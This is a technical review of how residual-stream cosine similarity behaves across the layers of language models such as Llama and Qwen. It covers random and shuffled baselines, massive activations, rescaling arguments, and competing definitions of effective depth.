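Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, measured the cosine similarity across each block of Llama 3.1 8B, using the last token of 1,000 text samples. The similarity rose with depth and was higher across attention blocks than across MLP blocks. The MLP writes were longer than the attention writes, which fits their larger turns. Writes grew longer in later layers even as the turns became smaller. Both can happen if the stream grew faster than the writes, so that relative norms fell.

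A layer can write a sizable vector to the stream even when its input and output are highly similar. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) labels some layers "idle" when this similarity exceeds 0.95, on the grounds that they contribute little new information. But a similarity of 0.95 is a turn of 18 degrees, which requires a write at least 31% as long as the stream, and even a similarity of 0.99 requires one at least 14% as long.

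Such turns can add up. If each of 50 layers had a similarity of 0.99 and wrote at right angles to everything before it, the similarity between the first and last states would be 0.61. *OrthoRank* (2025) found that similarity fell as the gap between layers widened in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. The exception was the "sink" token at the start of the text, which receives a large share of attention and hardly changes direction. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) tested 1,000 passages of 1,024 tokens each and also found that neighbouring states were highly similar but the changes accumulated.

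#### Two published explanations

High similarity between neighbouring layers does not require anisotropy, the tendency of a model's vectors to cluster around a few shared directions, though Csordás and colleagues attribute the high similarity in Llama 3.1 70B to it. The formula compares one token's stream before and after a write, so different tokens' streams need not have anything in common. Even if the streams pointed evenly in all directions, a relative norm of 0.2 would give a similarity of at least 0.98.

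Anisotropy may still contribute indirectly, because a long component shared by all the streams would make $h$ longer and therefore $r$ smaller. Subtracting the average stream over many tokens at each layer and measuring again would show how much of the similarity comes from this component. *OrthoRank* instead attributes the similarity to the residual connections, which carry the old stream forward. This explanation is closer to the formula, but it also requires the writes to be short, since an orthogonal write as long as the stream gives a similarity of only 0.71.

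Around individual OPT blocks, $\cos(h, h + m)$ was close to 1 and $\cos(h, m)$ was close to 0. *Deja Vu* attributes both values to the stream being much longer than the write, but this explains only the first, because the cosine between two vectors does not depend on their lengths. For example, the write $m = 0.01h$ is a hundredth as long as the stream, yet its cosine with the stream is 1. The near-zero values in OPT are a separate fact about the directions of the writes, and the first thing to compare them with is the cosine that two unrelated vectors would have.

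## What value counts as different from zero

The cosine between a write and its incoming stream is almost never exactly 0, even if the two are unrelated. A small positive or negative value therefore means little without a baseline, and the simplest baseline is the cosine between two random directions.

### Random directions

Hold one vector fixed and draw the direction of the other at random, with every direction equally likely. Each direction is as likely as its opposite, so the mean cosine is 0. To find the spread, choose coordinates so that the fixed vector lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate $u_1$ of a random unit vector. The $d$ squared coordinates of that vector add up to 1 and have equal expected values, so

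$$\mathbb{E}[c^2] = \mathbb{E}[u_1^2] = \frac{1}{d}$$

The cosine between two independent random directions in $d$ dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. This standard deviation is 0.025 for the 1,600 dimensions of the largest GPT-2, 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.011 for the 8,192 dimensions of Llama 3.1 70B. In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of −0.1 is more than six standard deviations below zero.

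These figures apply to a single token, while published curves average over many. With 1,000 independent tokens, the standard deviation of the average would be only 0.0005, so almost any average would look significant. But tokens from the same text are not independent, so error bars should come from resampling whole prompts. Csordás and colleagues used ten math problems, so their effective sample size is closer to ten than to the number of tokens. More data reduces chance error, but if unrelated writes and streams have a nonzero average cosine, that offset remains however many tokens are averaged.

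Unsigned measures need a different baseline. The ratio that He and colleagues use depends on $|c|$, which averages about $0.8/\sqrt{d}$ for random directions, or 0.012 in 4,096 dimensions.

### Why the random baseline is too lenient

The formula $1/\sqrt{d}$ assumes the vectors are spread evenly over all dimensions. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* found that 500 to 800 directions explain 80% of the variance in a layer's writes in Llama 3.1 8B. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026) also reports that layer updates lie mostly in a low-dimensional subspace. The cosine between two random vectors spread evenly over the same $k$ dimensions has standard deviation $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.045 for $k = 500$ and 0.035 for $k = 800$.

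The spread also depends on how far the two sets of directions overlap. If writes and streams have mean zero and covariance matrices $\Sigma_m$ and $\Sigma_h$, then approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[c^2] \approx \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_m \Sigma_h)}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_m)\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_h)}$$

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. An even spread over the same $k$ directions gives $1/k$. If the writes and streams occupy completely separate directions, the result is 0.

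Low dimensionality changes the spread but leaves the mean cosine at 0. A shared mean vector shifts the mean itself. Split each incoming stream into its average over tokens and the token's own deviation, $h = \bar{h} + \tilde{h}$, and do the same for the write, $m = \bar{m} + \tilde{m}$. The deviations average to zero, so

$$\mathbb{E}[m \cdot h] = \bar{m} \cdot \bar{h} + \mathbb{E}[\tilde{m} \cdot \tilde{h}]$$

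If the write does not depend on the token's own content, the last term is 0 but the first term remains. When lengths vary little between tokens, the average cosine is then roughly

$$\bar{c} \approx \frac{\lVert \bar{m} \rVert}{\lVert m \rVert} \cdot \frac{\lVert \bar{h} \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert} \cdot \cos(\bar{m},\, \bar{h})$$

Suppose the mean write is half as long as a typical write, the mean stream is 60% as long as a typical stream, and the angle between the two means is 60 degrees. The average cosine is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15, although the write carries no information about the token.

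The extreme case is a block that adds the same vector at every position. Its average cosine is positive if that vector points towards the mean stream and negative if it points away. As in the previous section, a positive value means that part of the write lengthens the stream, but it is not evidence that the block detected something in a particular token and strengthened it.

This offset can change with depth. *OrthoRank* found that in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, other tokens' streams gradually align with the nearly static stream of the sink token. As streams align, their mean vector becomes longer relative to the individual streams, so each block needs its own baseline.

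### How to measure the offset

**Shuffling.** The most direct remedy is to pair each write with the incoming stream of a different token at the same block. If the two tokens are independent, the average cosine over such pairs is the dot product of two average unit vectors:

$$\bar{c}_{\text{shuffled}} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{m}{\lVert m \rVert}\right] \cdot \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}\right]$$

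The baseline's mean takes little compute, and you need actual pairs only to measure its spread. The ordinary average minus the shuffled average is the part that depends on the token. If the ordinary average is 0.18 and the shuffled average is 0.15, only 0.03 is specific to the token.

The two tokens should come from different documents, because streams at nearby positions resemble each other. In *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026) explain this for untrained attention blocks that average evenly over earlier positions. If each position attends to the latest 64 tokens, the outputs at neighbouring positions share 63 of their 64 terms. If each position attends to the whole preceding text, the outputs at positions 990 and 1,000 share 99% of their terms. In their models, which combine both kinds of attention, the similarity between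 nearby positions existed before training and grew during it.

A stricter version pairs occurrences of the same word. *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) used this control for a related question, whether a stream state is closer to the endpoint of its own context than to those of other contexts. Each model received 2,000 contexts from distinct documents, 40 for each of 50 frequent final tokens. In all six models, states were on average closer to their own endpoints from the first measured layer onward, so word identity did not explain the whole effect. The same pairing would show whether a block's cosine reflects the context or only the current word.

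**Subtracting means.** Another option is to compute $\cos(m - \bar{m},\, h - \bar{h})$, which shows whether the block's write and the token's stream deviate from their means in similar directions. The result generally differs from the ordinary average minus the shuffled one because the centered vectors are shorter. In the example with averages of 0.18 and 0.15, it would be about 0.04 instead of 0.03. The centered cosine also doesn't give the change in the stream's length or direction, so it should accompany the ordinary value rather than replace it.

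In a newly initialized model, each block's output matrix is random and independent of the stream it writes to. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) uses this independence to add the squared lengths of the stream and the write without a cross term. Averaged over many random initializations, the expected residual cosine similarity is 0. Within one model, the average over tokens need not shrink towards 0 as more tokens are included, because all tokens pass through the same random matrix and their streams already share directions. Measuring the range of values for untrained models therefore requires several random seeds.

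Looped transformers, which pass the stream through the same layers several times, are an exception. *Loop-μP* (2026) reports that the writes from different passes align even at initialization. From the second pass on, the stream already contains a write that points in a similar direction, which would make the cosine positive before any training.

An untrained model shows how much cosine similarity the architecture produces on its own, but it lacks the mean vectors that a model acquires in training, so it cannot replace the shuffled baseline.

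### The missing baseline

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* reports a shuffled baseline for a related measure, the cosine between the writes of adjacent layers. The baseline pairs each layer's write on one token with the next layer's write on a different token, using layers 4 to 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Its mean was −0.004 and its standard deviation was 0.033, twice the standard deviation for random directions. The paper's threshold of −0.1 for one layer correcting another is therefore about three standard deviations below the mean, whereas it would be about six for random directions.

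There seems to be no published baseline for writes against the incoming stream. Csordás and colleagues introduced the measure without a random, shuffled or untrained baseline. The numbers for adjacent layers are a poor substitute. Their mean is near zero, which means that the average writes of neighbouring layers hardly align, but the stream also contains the embedding and the sum of all earlier writes, so its mean vector may be much longer. A spread of 0.033 is a reasonable first guess for single tokens, but the mean could be quite different from zero.

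The value treated as zero matters most for Hu and colleagues' effective depth, the layer where their averaged curve turns positive. Suppose the curve rises steadily from −0.1 at layer 20 to 0.1 at layer 40, crossing zero at layer 30. If the shuffled baseline were 0.03 at every layer, measuring from that baseline would move the crossing to layer 33, or further if the curve were flatter.

### When a few coordinates decide the cosine

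A cosine is a sum with one term for each coordinate, and coordinate $i$ contributes

$$\frac{m_i}{\lVert m \rVert} \cdot \frac{h_i}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Suppose a residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 100 and the rest about 1 in size, so that its length is about 119. If a write of length 10 has a value of 2 in the large coordinate, that coordinate alone adds (2/10) × (100/119) ≈ 0.17 to the cosine similarity, even though it holds only 4% of the write's squared length. If the value is −2, the coordinate adds −0.17.

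*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) applied this decomposition to the cosines between random pairs of tokens in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, all with 768 dimensions. In the last layer of GPT-2, the average cosine was 0.885, and three coordinates accounted for 97% of it. In layer 11 of XLNet, one coordinate accounted for more than 99%.

Such coordinates can also determine which pairs look similar. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed a single coordinate from XLNet's last layer, the cosines over the remaining 767 explained only 3% of the variance in the original cosines. They then set individual coordinates to zero and found that the ones that dominated the cosine were not the ones that changed the model's predictions most.

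Unlike a comparison between two streams, residual cosine similarity compares a stream with a block's write, so a large stream coordinate matters only if the write also has a sizable value there. The cosine can still be split into one term per coordinate in the same way, and anyone who has recorded the vectors can list the largest terms. If five coordinates produce most of a layer's cosine, the value describes those five coordinates and not the stream as a whole.

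Timkey and van Schijndel addressed this by standardizing each coordinate (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation), which made cosines agree better with human judgments of word similarity. For residual cosine similarity, standardization has the same drawback as centering, because the result no longer determines how the write changes the stream's length. Recomputing the cosine without the largest coordinates is a simpler check.

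### Massive activations and the first token

A more extreme case affects only a few tokens. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found single entries of the stream thousands of times larger than the median entry. In Llama-2-7B, these occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first period or newline. The two values average about 2,557 and −1,507, while the median size is about 0.2. They appear abruptly in layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30, and shrink in the last few layers.

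When Sun and colleagues set these entries to zero where they first appear, the model's accuracy on a set of standard tasks fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values had almost no effect. The entries therefore act as constants that the model depends on and that are largely independent of the text. Timkey and van Schijndel found something different for dominant coordinates, so a coordinate's size alone does not show whether it matters.

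Later work has traced how these values arise. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that a single input coordinate of one MLP block controls them. When its value is extreme enough, the block's output reduces to a mixture of a few columns of its output matrix, so the block writes in nearly the same direction regardless of the token. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that the token's stream then stays largely unchanged across the following layers. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) found that networks without residual connections still formed massive activations in early layers, but these mostly did not reach later layers.

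At such a token, the usual readings of the cosine break down. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, the first token's stream lies almost entirely along two coordinates, so the cosine of a write is roughly

$$c \approx \frac{0.86\, m_{1415} - 0.51\, m_{2533}}{\lVert m \rVert}$$

and the other 4,094 entries of the write matter only through its length. The relative norm is also tiny, so even a cosine far from zero has little effect on the stream. Near the end, the model has to remove the large values, and a write that removes most of them must have a cosine close to −1. That would look like strong suppression of content, although the write only removes a constant.

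One token can shift an average of cosines only by a limited amount. In a prompt of 50 tokens, a single cosine of −1 lowers the average by 0.02, which can still change the sign of a small value. This limit doesn't apply to methods that pool the raw vectors first.

*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) reports an example of this problem. The paper calculates effective depth from the similarity of pooled streams across layers and compares it with the value that mutually orthogonal writes would give. In Llama 3.1 8B, where the first token's stream peaks at 310 times the ordinary length, effective depth was 24% below that reference with the first token included and 41% below with it excluded. In Gemma 3 12B, it was 17% above the reference without controls and at least 27% below under every control, including one that gives all tokens equal length before pooling.

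The first token therefore belongs in a separate curve, but in some models separating it is not enough. Sun and colleagues found massive activations only at the starting token in GPT-2 and Llama-2-13B, but in Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B they also found them at punctuation and words such as "and" or "of". Such tokens can be found with their rule of thumb that an entry is massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median.

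Newer architectures may still have massive activations. Sun and colleagues prevented them by adding trainable key and value vectors to attention. But *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their output, and the massive activations reappeared inside that channel.

### The all-ones direction

The mean that LayerNorm subtracts is a vector's component along $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, which affects the raw cosine but not what the model computes. If $s_h$ and $s_m$ are the cosines of the stream and the write with the all-ones direction, and $c'$ is their cosine after its removal, then

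$$c = s_h s_m + \sqrt{(1 - s_h^2)(1 - s_m^2)}\; c'$$

*Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) reports the angle between the residual stream and the all-ones direction, measured on a million Wikipedia tokens. The average was 101.5 degrees in GPT-2 XL, which gives $s_h \approx -0.2$. A write with $s_m = -0.3$ would then gain 0.06 in cosine similarity from a direction that the model ignores. In the six other models, the averages were between 88.7 and 90.0 degrees, so $s_h s_m$ would usually be small.

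*SliceGPT* (2024) gives a good reason to remove the all-ones component from both vectors before computing their cosine. It converts a LayerNorm model into an equivalent RMSNorm model by building the mean subtraction into the matrices that write to the residual stream. The two models give the same outputs but can have different raw cosines, and removing the component eliminates that difference. Llama and other models trained with RMSNorm use this component, so it should be kept for them.

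### Does the value depend on arbitrary scaling?

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) raised a more basic objection in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* They studied recommender models that give each user and each item a vector and predict interest from the dot product. Doubling one coordinate in every user vector and halving it in every item vector leaves all predictions the same but changes the cosine between two items. In one case, a rescaling made the cosine between any two different items exactly 0.

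The training objective determines whether the scaling is arbitrary. It is arbitrary when the penalty applies to the product of the user and item matrices, but not when each matrix has its own penalty. Steck and colleagues expected similar or larger problems in deep models, where different layers may have different penalties.

The corresponding change to a transformer would multiply each coordinate of the residual stream by its own factor. The embedding and every output matrix would apply the factors, and every input matrix would undo them. A model without normalization would still compute the same function, so its residual cosine similarity would be arbitrary.

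RMSNorm prevents this in pre-norm models because it divides by the length of the stream, and scaling coordinates by unequal factors changes the lengths of different streams by different amounts. The only linear changes of coordinates that are always compatible with this division are rotations, reflections and a common rescaling of all coordinates. *QuaRot* (2024) moves the learned scales into neighbouring matrices and can then rotate a model's internal vectors without changing its output. In a numerical test with a random rotation, *KroQuant* (2026) found an error of about two millionths for RMSNorm and 0.92 for LayerNorm. None of these changes alters a cosine, so the exact form of the objection does not apply to pre-norm models with RMSNorm.

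Bouhsine's *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026), a reply to Steck and colleagues, similarly argues that normalizing during training removes the freedom. But Bouhsine concedes that deep networks remain a problem, because several training choices affect the scale of each layer.

The objection still holds in an approximate form. For example, $h = (10, 0.5)$ and $m = (0.3, 0.4)$ have a cosine of 0.64. Doubling the second coordinate in both vectors gives $(10, 1)$ and $(0.3, 0.8)$, with a cosine of 0.44. If the next block's input matrix undoes the doubling, the only remaining difference is that its normalized input is about 1% shorter. Two models can therefore behave almost identically and have quite different cosines if the rescaled coordinates contribute little to the stream's length but a lot to the write's.

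The objection is much stronger for OLMo 2, whose blocks read the stream without normalizing it. The learned scale on each block's output can include any set of positive factors, and the next input matrices can undo them exactly. The change affects the output only through the normalization before the output layer, where it multiplies all the logits at a position by the same positive number. The ranking of possible next tokens stays the same, and only the model's confidence changes. A difference in cosine between OLMo 2 and a pre-norm model such as Llama may therefore come from the scale that training happened to produce.

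## What has been measured across the layers of language models

Later studies build on curves that Csordás and colleagues measured in Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model, by averaging the cosines over ten GSM8K problems. The values are near zero in the first layer, then mostly positive, then mostly negative for the rest of the first half. Near the middle of the model they abruptly become positive, and the later layers write mostly in the stream's direction.

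They describe the attention, MLP and whole-layer curves together and interpret the stages as gathering context from neighbouring tokens, refining features, erasing them and strengthening them. They base these labels on the sign of the cosine and the assumption that features are orthogonal. The curves do not identify which features changed.

Relative norms change at about the same depth. They are fairly steady through the first half, drop sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rise again in the last few layers. Because the parallel coefficient is $\alpha = rc$, a positive cosine in the second half rescales the stream less than a negative cosine of the same size in the first half.

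The cosine curve affects the relative-norm curve because positive cosines lengthen the stream, which reduces later relative norms. Suppose every write has length 0.2 and the stream starts at length 1. With a cosine of −0.1, the stream keeps its length and the relative norm stays at 0.2. With a cosine of 0.1, the relative norm falls gradually to 0.12 over twenty writes. A sharp drop within a layer or two therefore also requires shorter writes.

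Csordás and colleagues repeated the measurements on other Llama 3.1 models and on Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They describe all the cosine curves as consistent with the first one, but the relative norms vary more. In Qwen3, the relative norms drop less in the later layers, especially in the 14B model. In the 32B model, the early layers contribute less than the late ones, the reverse of Llama. So a model can show the same broad sequence of signs without the drop in relative norm.

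### Attention and MLP blocks in Qwen models

Attention and MLP blocks can behave quite differently, as Tan and colleagues found when they plotted the two separately for several Qwen models. The attention cosines are consistently positive in Qwen3 and smaller in magnitude in Qwen2.5. In both generations, the MLP cosines are near zero in the lower layers, negative in the middle layers and positive in the upper layers. The direction shifts sharply in the final layer.

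In Qwen3, then, the negative cosine similarities in this stretch of layers come from the MLP blocks. Averaging over both block types would combine positive attention values with negative MLP values, and the sign of the result would depend on which were larger in magnitude.

The cosine does not depend on a write's length, so the smaller attention cosines in Qwen2.5 do not show the weaker "write-in strength" that Tan and colleagues infer from them.

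They also conclude that the middle MLP blocks suppress "vague signals" while adding knowledge stored in the model's weights. The negative cosines show only that what these blocks write points partly against the stream. To test the conclusion, someone would need to identify which directions shrink and show that they carry something vague, such as support for many unlikely next tokens.

Their main supporting evidence is a separate measurement of entropy, which is high when a probability distribution is spread over many tokens. They used the model's output matrix to convert each block's input and output into next-token distributions, then subtracted the input's entropy from the output's. For the MLP blocks of Qwen3-4B, the difference is positive in layers 1 to 6, about zero in layers 7 to 26 and negative in layers 27 to 36. They match these ranges to the near-zero, negative and positive cosines,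 respectively.

Tan and colleagues decoded the block's output without normalizing it, because normalization made the entropy curves less stable. This weakens the match as evidence, since without normalization a longer vector in the same direction gives a sharper distribution. With two possible tokens, for example, scaling the logits from 1 and 0 to 4 and 0 raises the first token's probability from 73% to 98%. Some of the change in entropy may therefore reflect the length of the writes.

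Positive cosines have also been interpreted in opposite ways, depending on the entropy. Positive attention cosines in Qwen3 have been associated with wider exploration of possible answers, and positive MLP cosines in the upper layers with convergence on one answer.

### Other model families and a reversed curve

In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) measured whole-layer cosines in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama models with up to 14 billion parameters. They used short puzzles about family relations instead of math problems. In most of the models, the writes were nearly orthogonal to the stream in the middle layers and became more aligned with it in later layers, while relative norms fell.

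This supports the second half of the Llama 3.1 70B curve better than the first. Curth and colleagues cut the first quarter of the layers and the final layer from their plots because the large relative norms there hid smaller differences elsewhere. Their plots therefore cannot confirm the near-zero start or the early positive stretch. They describe the middle layers as near-orthogonal rather than negative, so a clear phase of "erasure" may be less general than the rise that follows it.

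The main exception was Phi-1, where the trend in cosine similarity appeared reversed. Size alone probably doesn't explain this, since Phi-1.5 has the same 24 layers and 1.3 billion parameters and is not listed as an exception. Phi-1 learned mainly from Python code, so family stories are very unlike its training data, but nobody seems to have tested whether this causes the reversal. Running both models on code and on stories would be a simple first check.

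### From a change of sign to an effective depth

Hu and colleagues summarize the curve with the effective depth, the layer where the average of their three cosines becomes positive. They treat the layers before that point as composing new features and the layers after it as making minor refinements. Layers are numbered from 0, so the effective depth ratio is that layer's number plus one, divided by the total number of layers. For Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K, the average becomes positive at layer 46, and the model has 64 layers, so the ratio is 47/64, or 0.73.

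They applied this to twelve models from the Qwen2.5 family. At each of four sizes, they tested a base model, one tuned to follow instructions, and one trained on long written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The test sets were HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday description; GSM8K; and AIME24, a set of high-school contest problems.

For comparison, they defined two other effective depths with the logit lens. The first uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. It is the layer where the divergence between the lens's prediction and the final prediction drops below half its maximum. The second is the layer where the overlap between the five most likely tokens in each prediction first exceeds 0.3. The table gives the range of ratios over the three versions and three test sets.

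| Model size | Layers | Cosine | KL divergence | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.61–0.75 | 0.07–0.89 | 0.86–0.89 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.43–0.75 | 0.86–0.93 | 0.89–0.96 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.56–0.69 | 0.83–0.90 | 0.94–0.96 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.67–0.73 | 0.88–0.95 | 0.92–0.97 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the cosine ratio stays stable as models grow, and that larger models therefore contain more "ineffective" layers. The averages for the four sizes are 0.64, 0.62, 0.63 and 0.70, which fits their description except for the somewhat higher value at 32B.

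Another experiment by Csordás and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained linear maps to predict the streams of Qwen2.5-14B from those of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. The larger model seems to spread similar computations over more layers, though the experiment covered only one pair of models.

The three definitions give different effective depths for the same model. For Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K, the effective depth is 46 by the cosine, 57 by the KL divergence and 59 by the overlap. The number of layers after the crossing is 17 by the cosine and 4 by the overlap.

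Individual values can also vary widely between datasets. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the cosine crossing is at layer 16 on HellaSwag and AIME24 but at layer 11 on GSM8K. This five-layer difference is 18% of the model's depth, which is more than the difference between the average ratios of any two model sizes. Where the curve is flat, a small shift in the cosines is enough to move the crossing that far.

The KL definition has a worse outlier. For the 1.5B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, it places the end of the model's substantial work at layer 20 on HellaSwag, layer 24 on AIME24 and layer 1 on GSM8K. The GSM8K result is hard to believe, since the benchmark consists of math word problems. A threshold set at half the maximum depends on a single extreme value, so one unusual layer can change the result a lot. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics are somewhat unstable, particularly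 the two based on the logit lens.

The average of the three cosine curves can also cross zero at a layer where neither block's cosine changes sign. In Qwen3, the consistently positive attention values would raise the average and move its crossing earlier, even if the MLP blocks behaved as in Qwen2.5. Reporting separate crossings for attention and MLP would avoid this problem, but an attention curve that never turns negative would have no crossing.

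### What the sign change supports

In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine changes sign at the depth where relative norms drop, the logit lens starts to approach the final prediction, and skipping a layer begins to have less effect on later layers. Together, these measurements are good evidence that the model's processing changes near the middle, though most of the information about what changes comes from the measurements other than the cosine.

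The later logit-lens depths in the Qwen2.5 table are consistent with this, because Csordás and colleagues looked for the point where the lens's predictions start to converge, while Hu and colleagues used thresholds that a model reaches only after they have partly converged. The crossing may mark the start of a process that is half complete ten layers later, which would still make it a poor estimate of where useful work ends.

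Csordás and colleagues found that the early layers of Qwen3 32B, the model without the drop in relative norm, seem to work independently of one another, and that the model starts combining information across token positions only around layer 40. Neither finding could be predicted from the cosine curve alone.

A zero crossing is also a weak place to divide layers into two kinds. Two consecutive layers with cosines of −0.02 and 0.02 both write vectors that are more than 99.9% orthogonal to the stream, measured by squared length. This small difference does not make one layer effective and the other ineffective. Without a shuffled baseline, it is unclear whether zero is the right threshold.

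Another experiment suggests that alignment with the stream does not necessarily indicate wasted depth. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, trained models with the same architecture in different ways. One had all its layers from the start. Two others began shallow and grew during training, as the researchers repeatedly inserted copies of four middle layers. The growth methods, MIDAS and LIDAS, differ in which layers they copy.

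The three 1.7-billion-parameter models predicted held-out text about equally well, but their accuracy on math word problems was 13.8% with ordinary training, 16.1% with MIDAS and 18.6% with LIDAS. The researchers also read out predictions at each layer, using a small trained adapter to correct for the layers still to come. On a variable-assignment task, the ordinarily trained model was close to its final accuracy by layer 18, while the MIDAS and LIDAS models kept improving up to the last layer.

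Kapl and colleagues report that the attention blocks in the middle of the LIDAS model align better with the residual stream than those in the MIDAS model. LIDAS also did better on word problems. The comparison covers only a few models and does not show that alignment caused the improvement, but it is hard to reconcile with a rule that layers become ineffective once they write in the stream's direction. It also shows that the training procedure can change the cosines when the architecture stays the same.

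The sign change shows only that, in the Llama and Qwen models tested, the average write has a small component against the stream for much of the first half of the layers and a small component along it afterwards. The layer where the sign changes is useful for choosing which layers to examine more closely, and it can reasonably be compared across models if the prompts and averaging are identical.

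### Do harder problems use more layers?

Hu and colleagues found that harder problems did not shift the useful work to deeper layers, and concluded that the models do not adapt their depth to the difficulty of the task. Such a shift might be expected because, if a model solves a problem in steps within one forward pass, each step has to happen in a later layer than the steps it depends on.

Their numbers mostly agree with this. From HellaSwag to AIME24, the cosine crossing moves later in seven of the twelve models and does not move in the other five. But from GSM8K to AIME24, it moves later in three, earlier in four and does not move in five. The shift therefore seems to reflect the change from everyday descriptions to mathematics rather than the difficulty of the mathematics. The average ratios are 0.62 for HellaSwag and 0.66 for both math sets.

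Models trained on long reasoning did not use more depth either. On GSM8K, they crossed two to four layers earlier than the instruction-tuned models at every size. Hu and colleagues suggest that such models reason better because they write more intermediate steps, without deeper computation for each token.

Csordás and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different measure, the depth score. They estimate each layer's importance $e_l$ from how much skipping it changes the computation at later token positions, and then take a weighted average of the layer numbers:

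$$\text{depth score} = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

The score rises when later layers matter more. In tests with 20 examples at each level, it did not increase with the difficulty of competition math problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question.

They did find that later steps of a calculation relied on later layers in small models they trained from scratch on arithmetic, although this result comes from inspecting a few examples by hand. The fixed depth of processing in large pretrained models may therefore result from their training rather than from a limit of the transformer itself.

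#### Evidence from family puzzles

Curth and colleagues argue that the earlier comparisons were too coarse. GSM8K and AIME24 differ in much more than the number of reasoning steps, and averages over many answer tokens can hide changes at the few tokens where the reasoning happens. They therefore generated stories that describe a chain of family relations and end just before the word for how two of the people are related. In a two-step story, a man might have a son who has a sister, so the correct next word is "daughter". The chains had 2 to 10 steps, with 100 test stories for each length.

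In pretrained models, the cosines did not vary consistently with chain length. Where they differed, the writes tended to be closer to orthogonal for shorter chains, the opposite of what one would expect if harder problems required more new features. In GPT-2 and Pythia, though, they were sometimes closer to orthogonal for longer chains. The relative norms were slightly larger for longer chains in some middle and later layers when averaged over all tokens, but not at the final token, where the model has to produce the answer.

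The pattern became much clearer after Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. In one version they updated all the weights, and in another they trained only a small set of weights added to the attention blocks (a method called LoRA). In almost all of the fine-tuned models, the cosine was markedly lower for longer chains. The researchers interpret this as the models doing more novel computation for harder tasks.

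If a cosine falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the orthogonal part grows only from 95% to 99.5% of the write's length. A fall from 0.1 to −0.1 would leave it unchanged. Stories with more steps are also longer, so the final token attends to more text. Testing stories of the same length with different numbers of relevant steps would separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of story length.

Their other experiments, including those with the logit lens, provide stronger evidence. In several larger pretrained models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the lens's accuracy started to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference. Accuracy rose later on harder puzzles in models fine-tuned by updating all the weights, but not in those fine-tuned with LoRA.

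The logit lens also shows that late layers can change an answer substantially. In Phi-4-Reasoning, the lens's accuracy on ten-step stories reached 50% at intermediate layers and fell to 10% at the final layer. Curth and colleagues suspect the prompt format was partly responsible for the drop, because the model had been trained to expect a different one.

The researchers used causal patching to follow information between tokens. They changed one relation in a story so that the model's prediction changed, then ran the altered story again, replacing the residual stream at one token and layer with its value from the original story. If the original prediction returns, information about the changed relation passes through that point. Patching the changed word restores the prediction only in layers before later tokens have picked up the relation, while patching the final token restores it only after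 the relation has arrived there.

In pretrained models, information generally left the changed word at earlier layers when the chain was longer. It also reached the final token earlier in stories about siblings, but not in a second set with more varied relations. In both kinds of fine-tuned models, the transfer started earlier and finished later for longer chains. The models with all weights updated used the most layers for the transfer, but they lost their general ability to model language, with perplexities above 1,000 on ordinary text.

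These results show that at least some transformers can adapt their depth. The evidence for pretrained models is still limited and varies between families and analyses. It is compatible with the stable crossings in Qwen2.5, because the average direction of writes can stay much the same even when there is a change in which layers move a particular fact between tokens.

### Low effective depth without unused layers

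Gahtan and colleagues use the term effective depth for another quantity, based on comparing entire stream states instead of writes. They ran 10,000 passages through each of 16 models and averaged the stream over token positions at each layer. They compared layers with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity measure that ranges from 0 to 1. CKA is 1 when two layers arrange the passages in the same pattern, even if one is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other.

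If $\varrho(k)$ is the average CKA between layers that are $k$ apart, the effective depth of a model with $L$ layers is

$$D = \frac{L}{1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\left(1 - \frac{k}{L}\right)\varrho(k)}$$

The result is 1 if all the states have the same pattern and $L$ if they are completely unrelated. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, it is 1.47.

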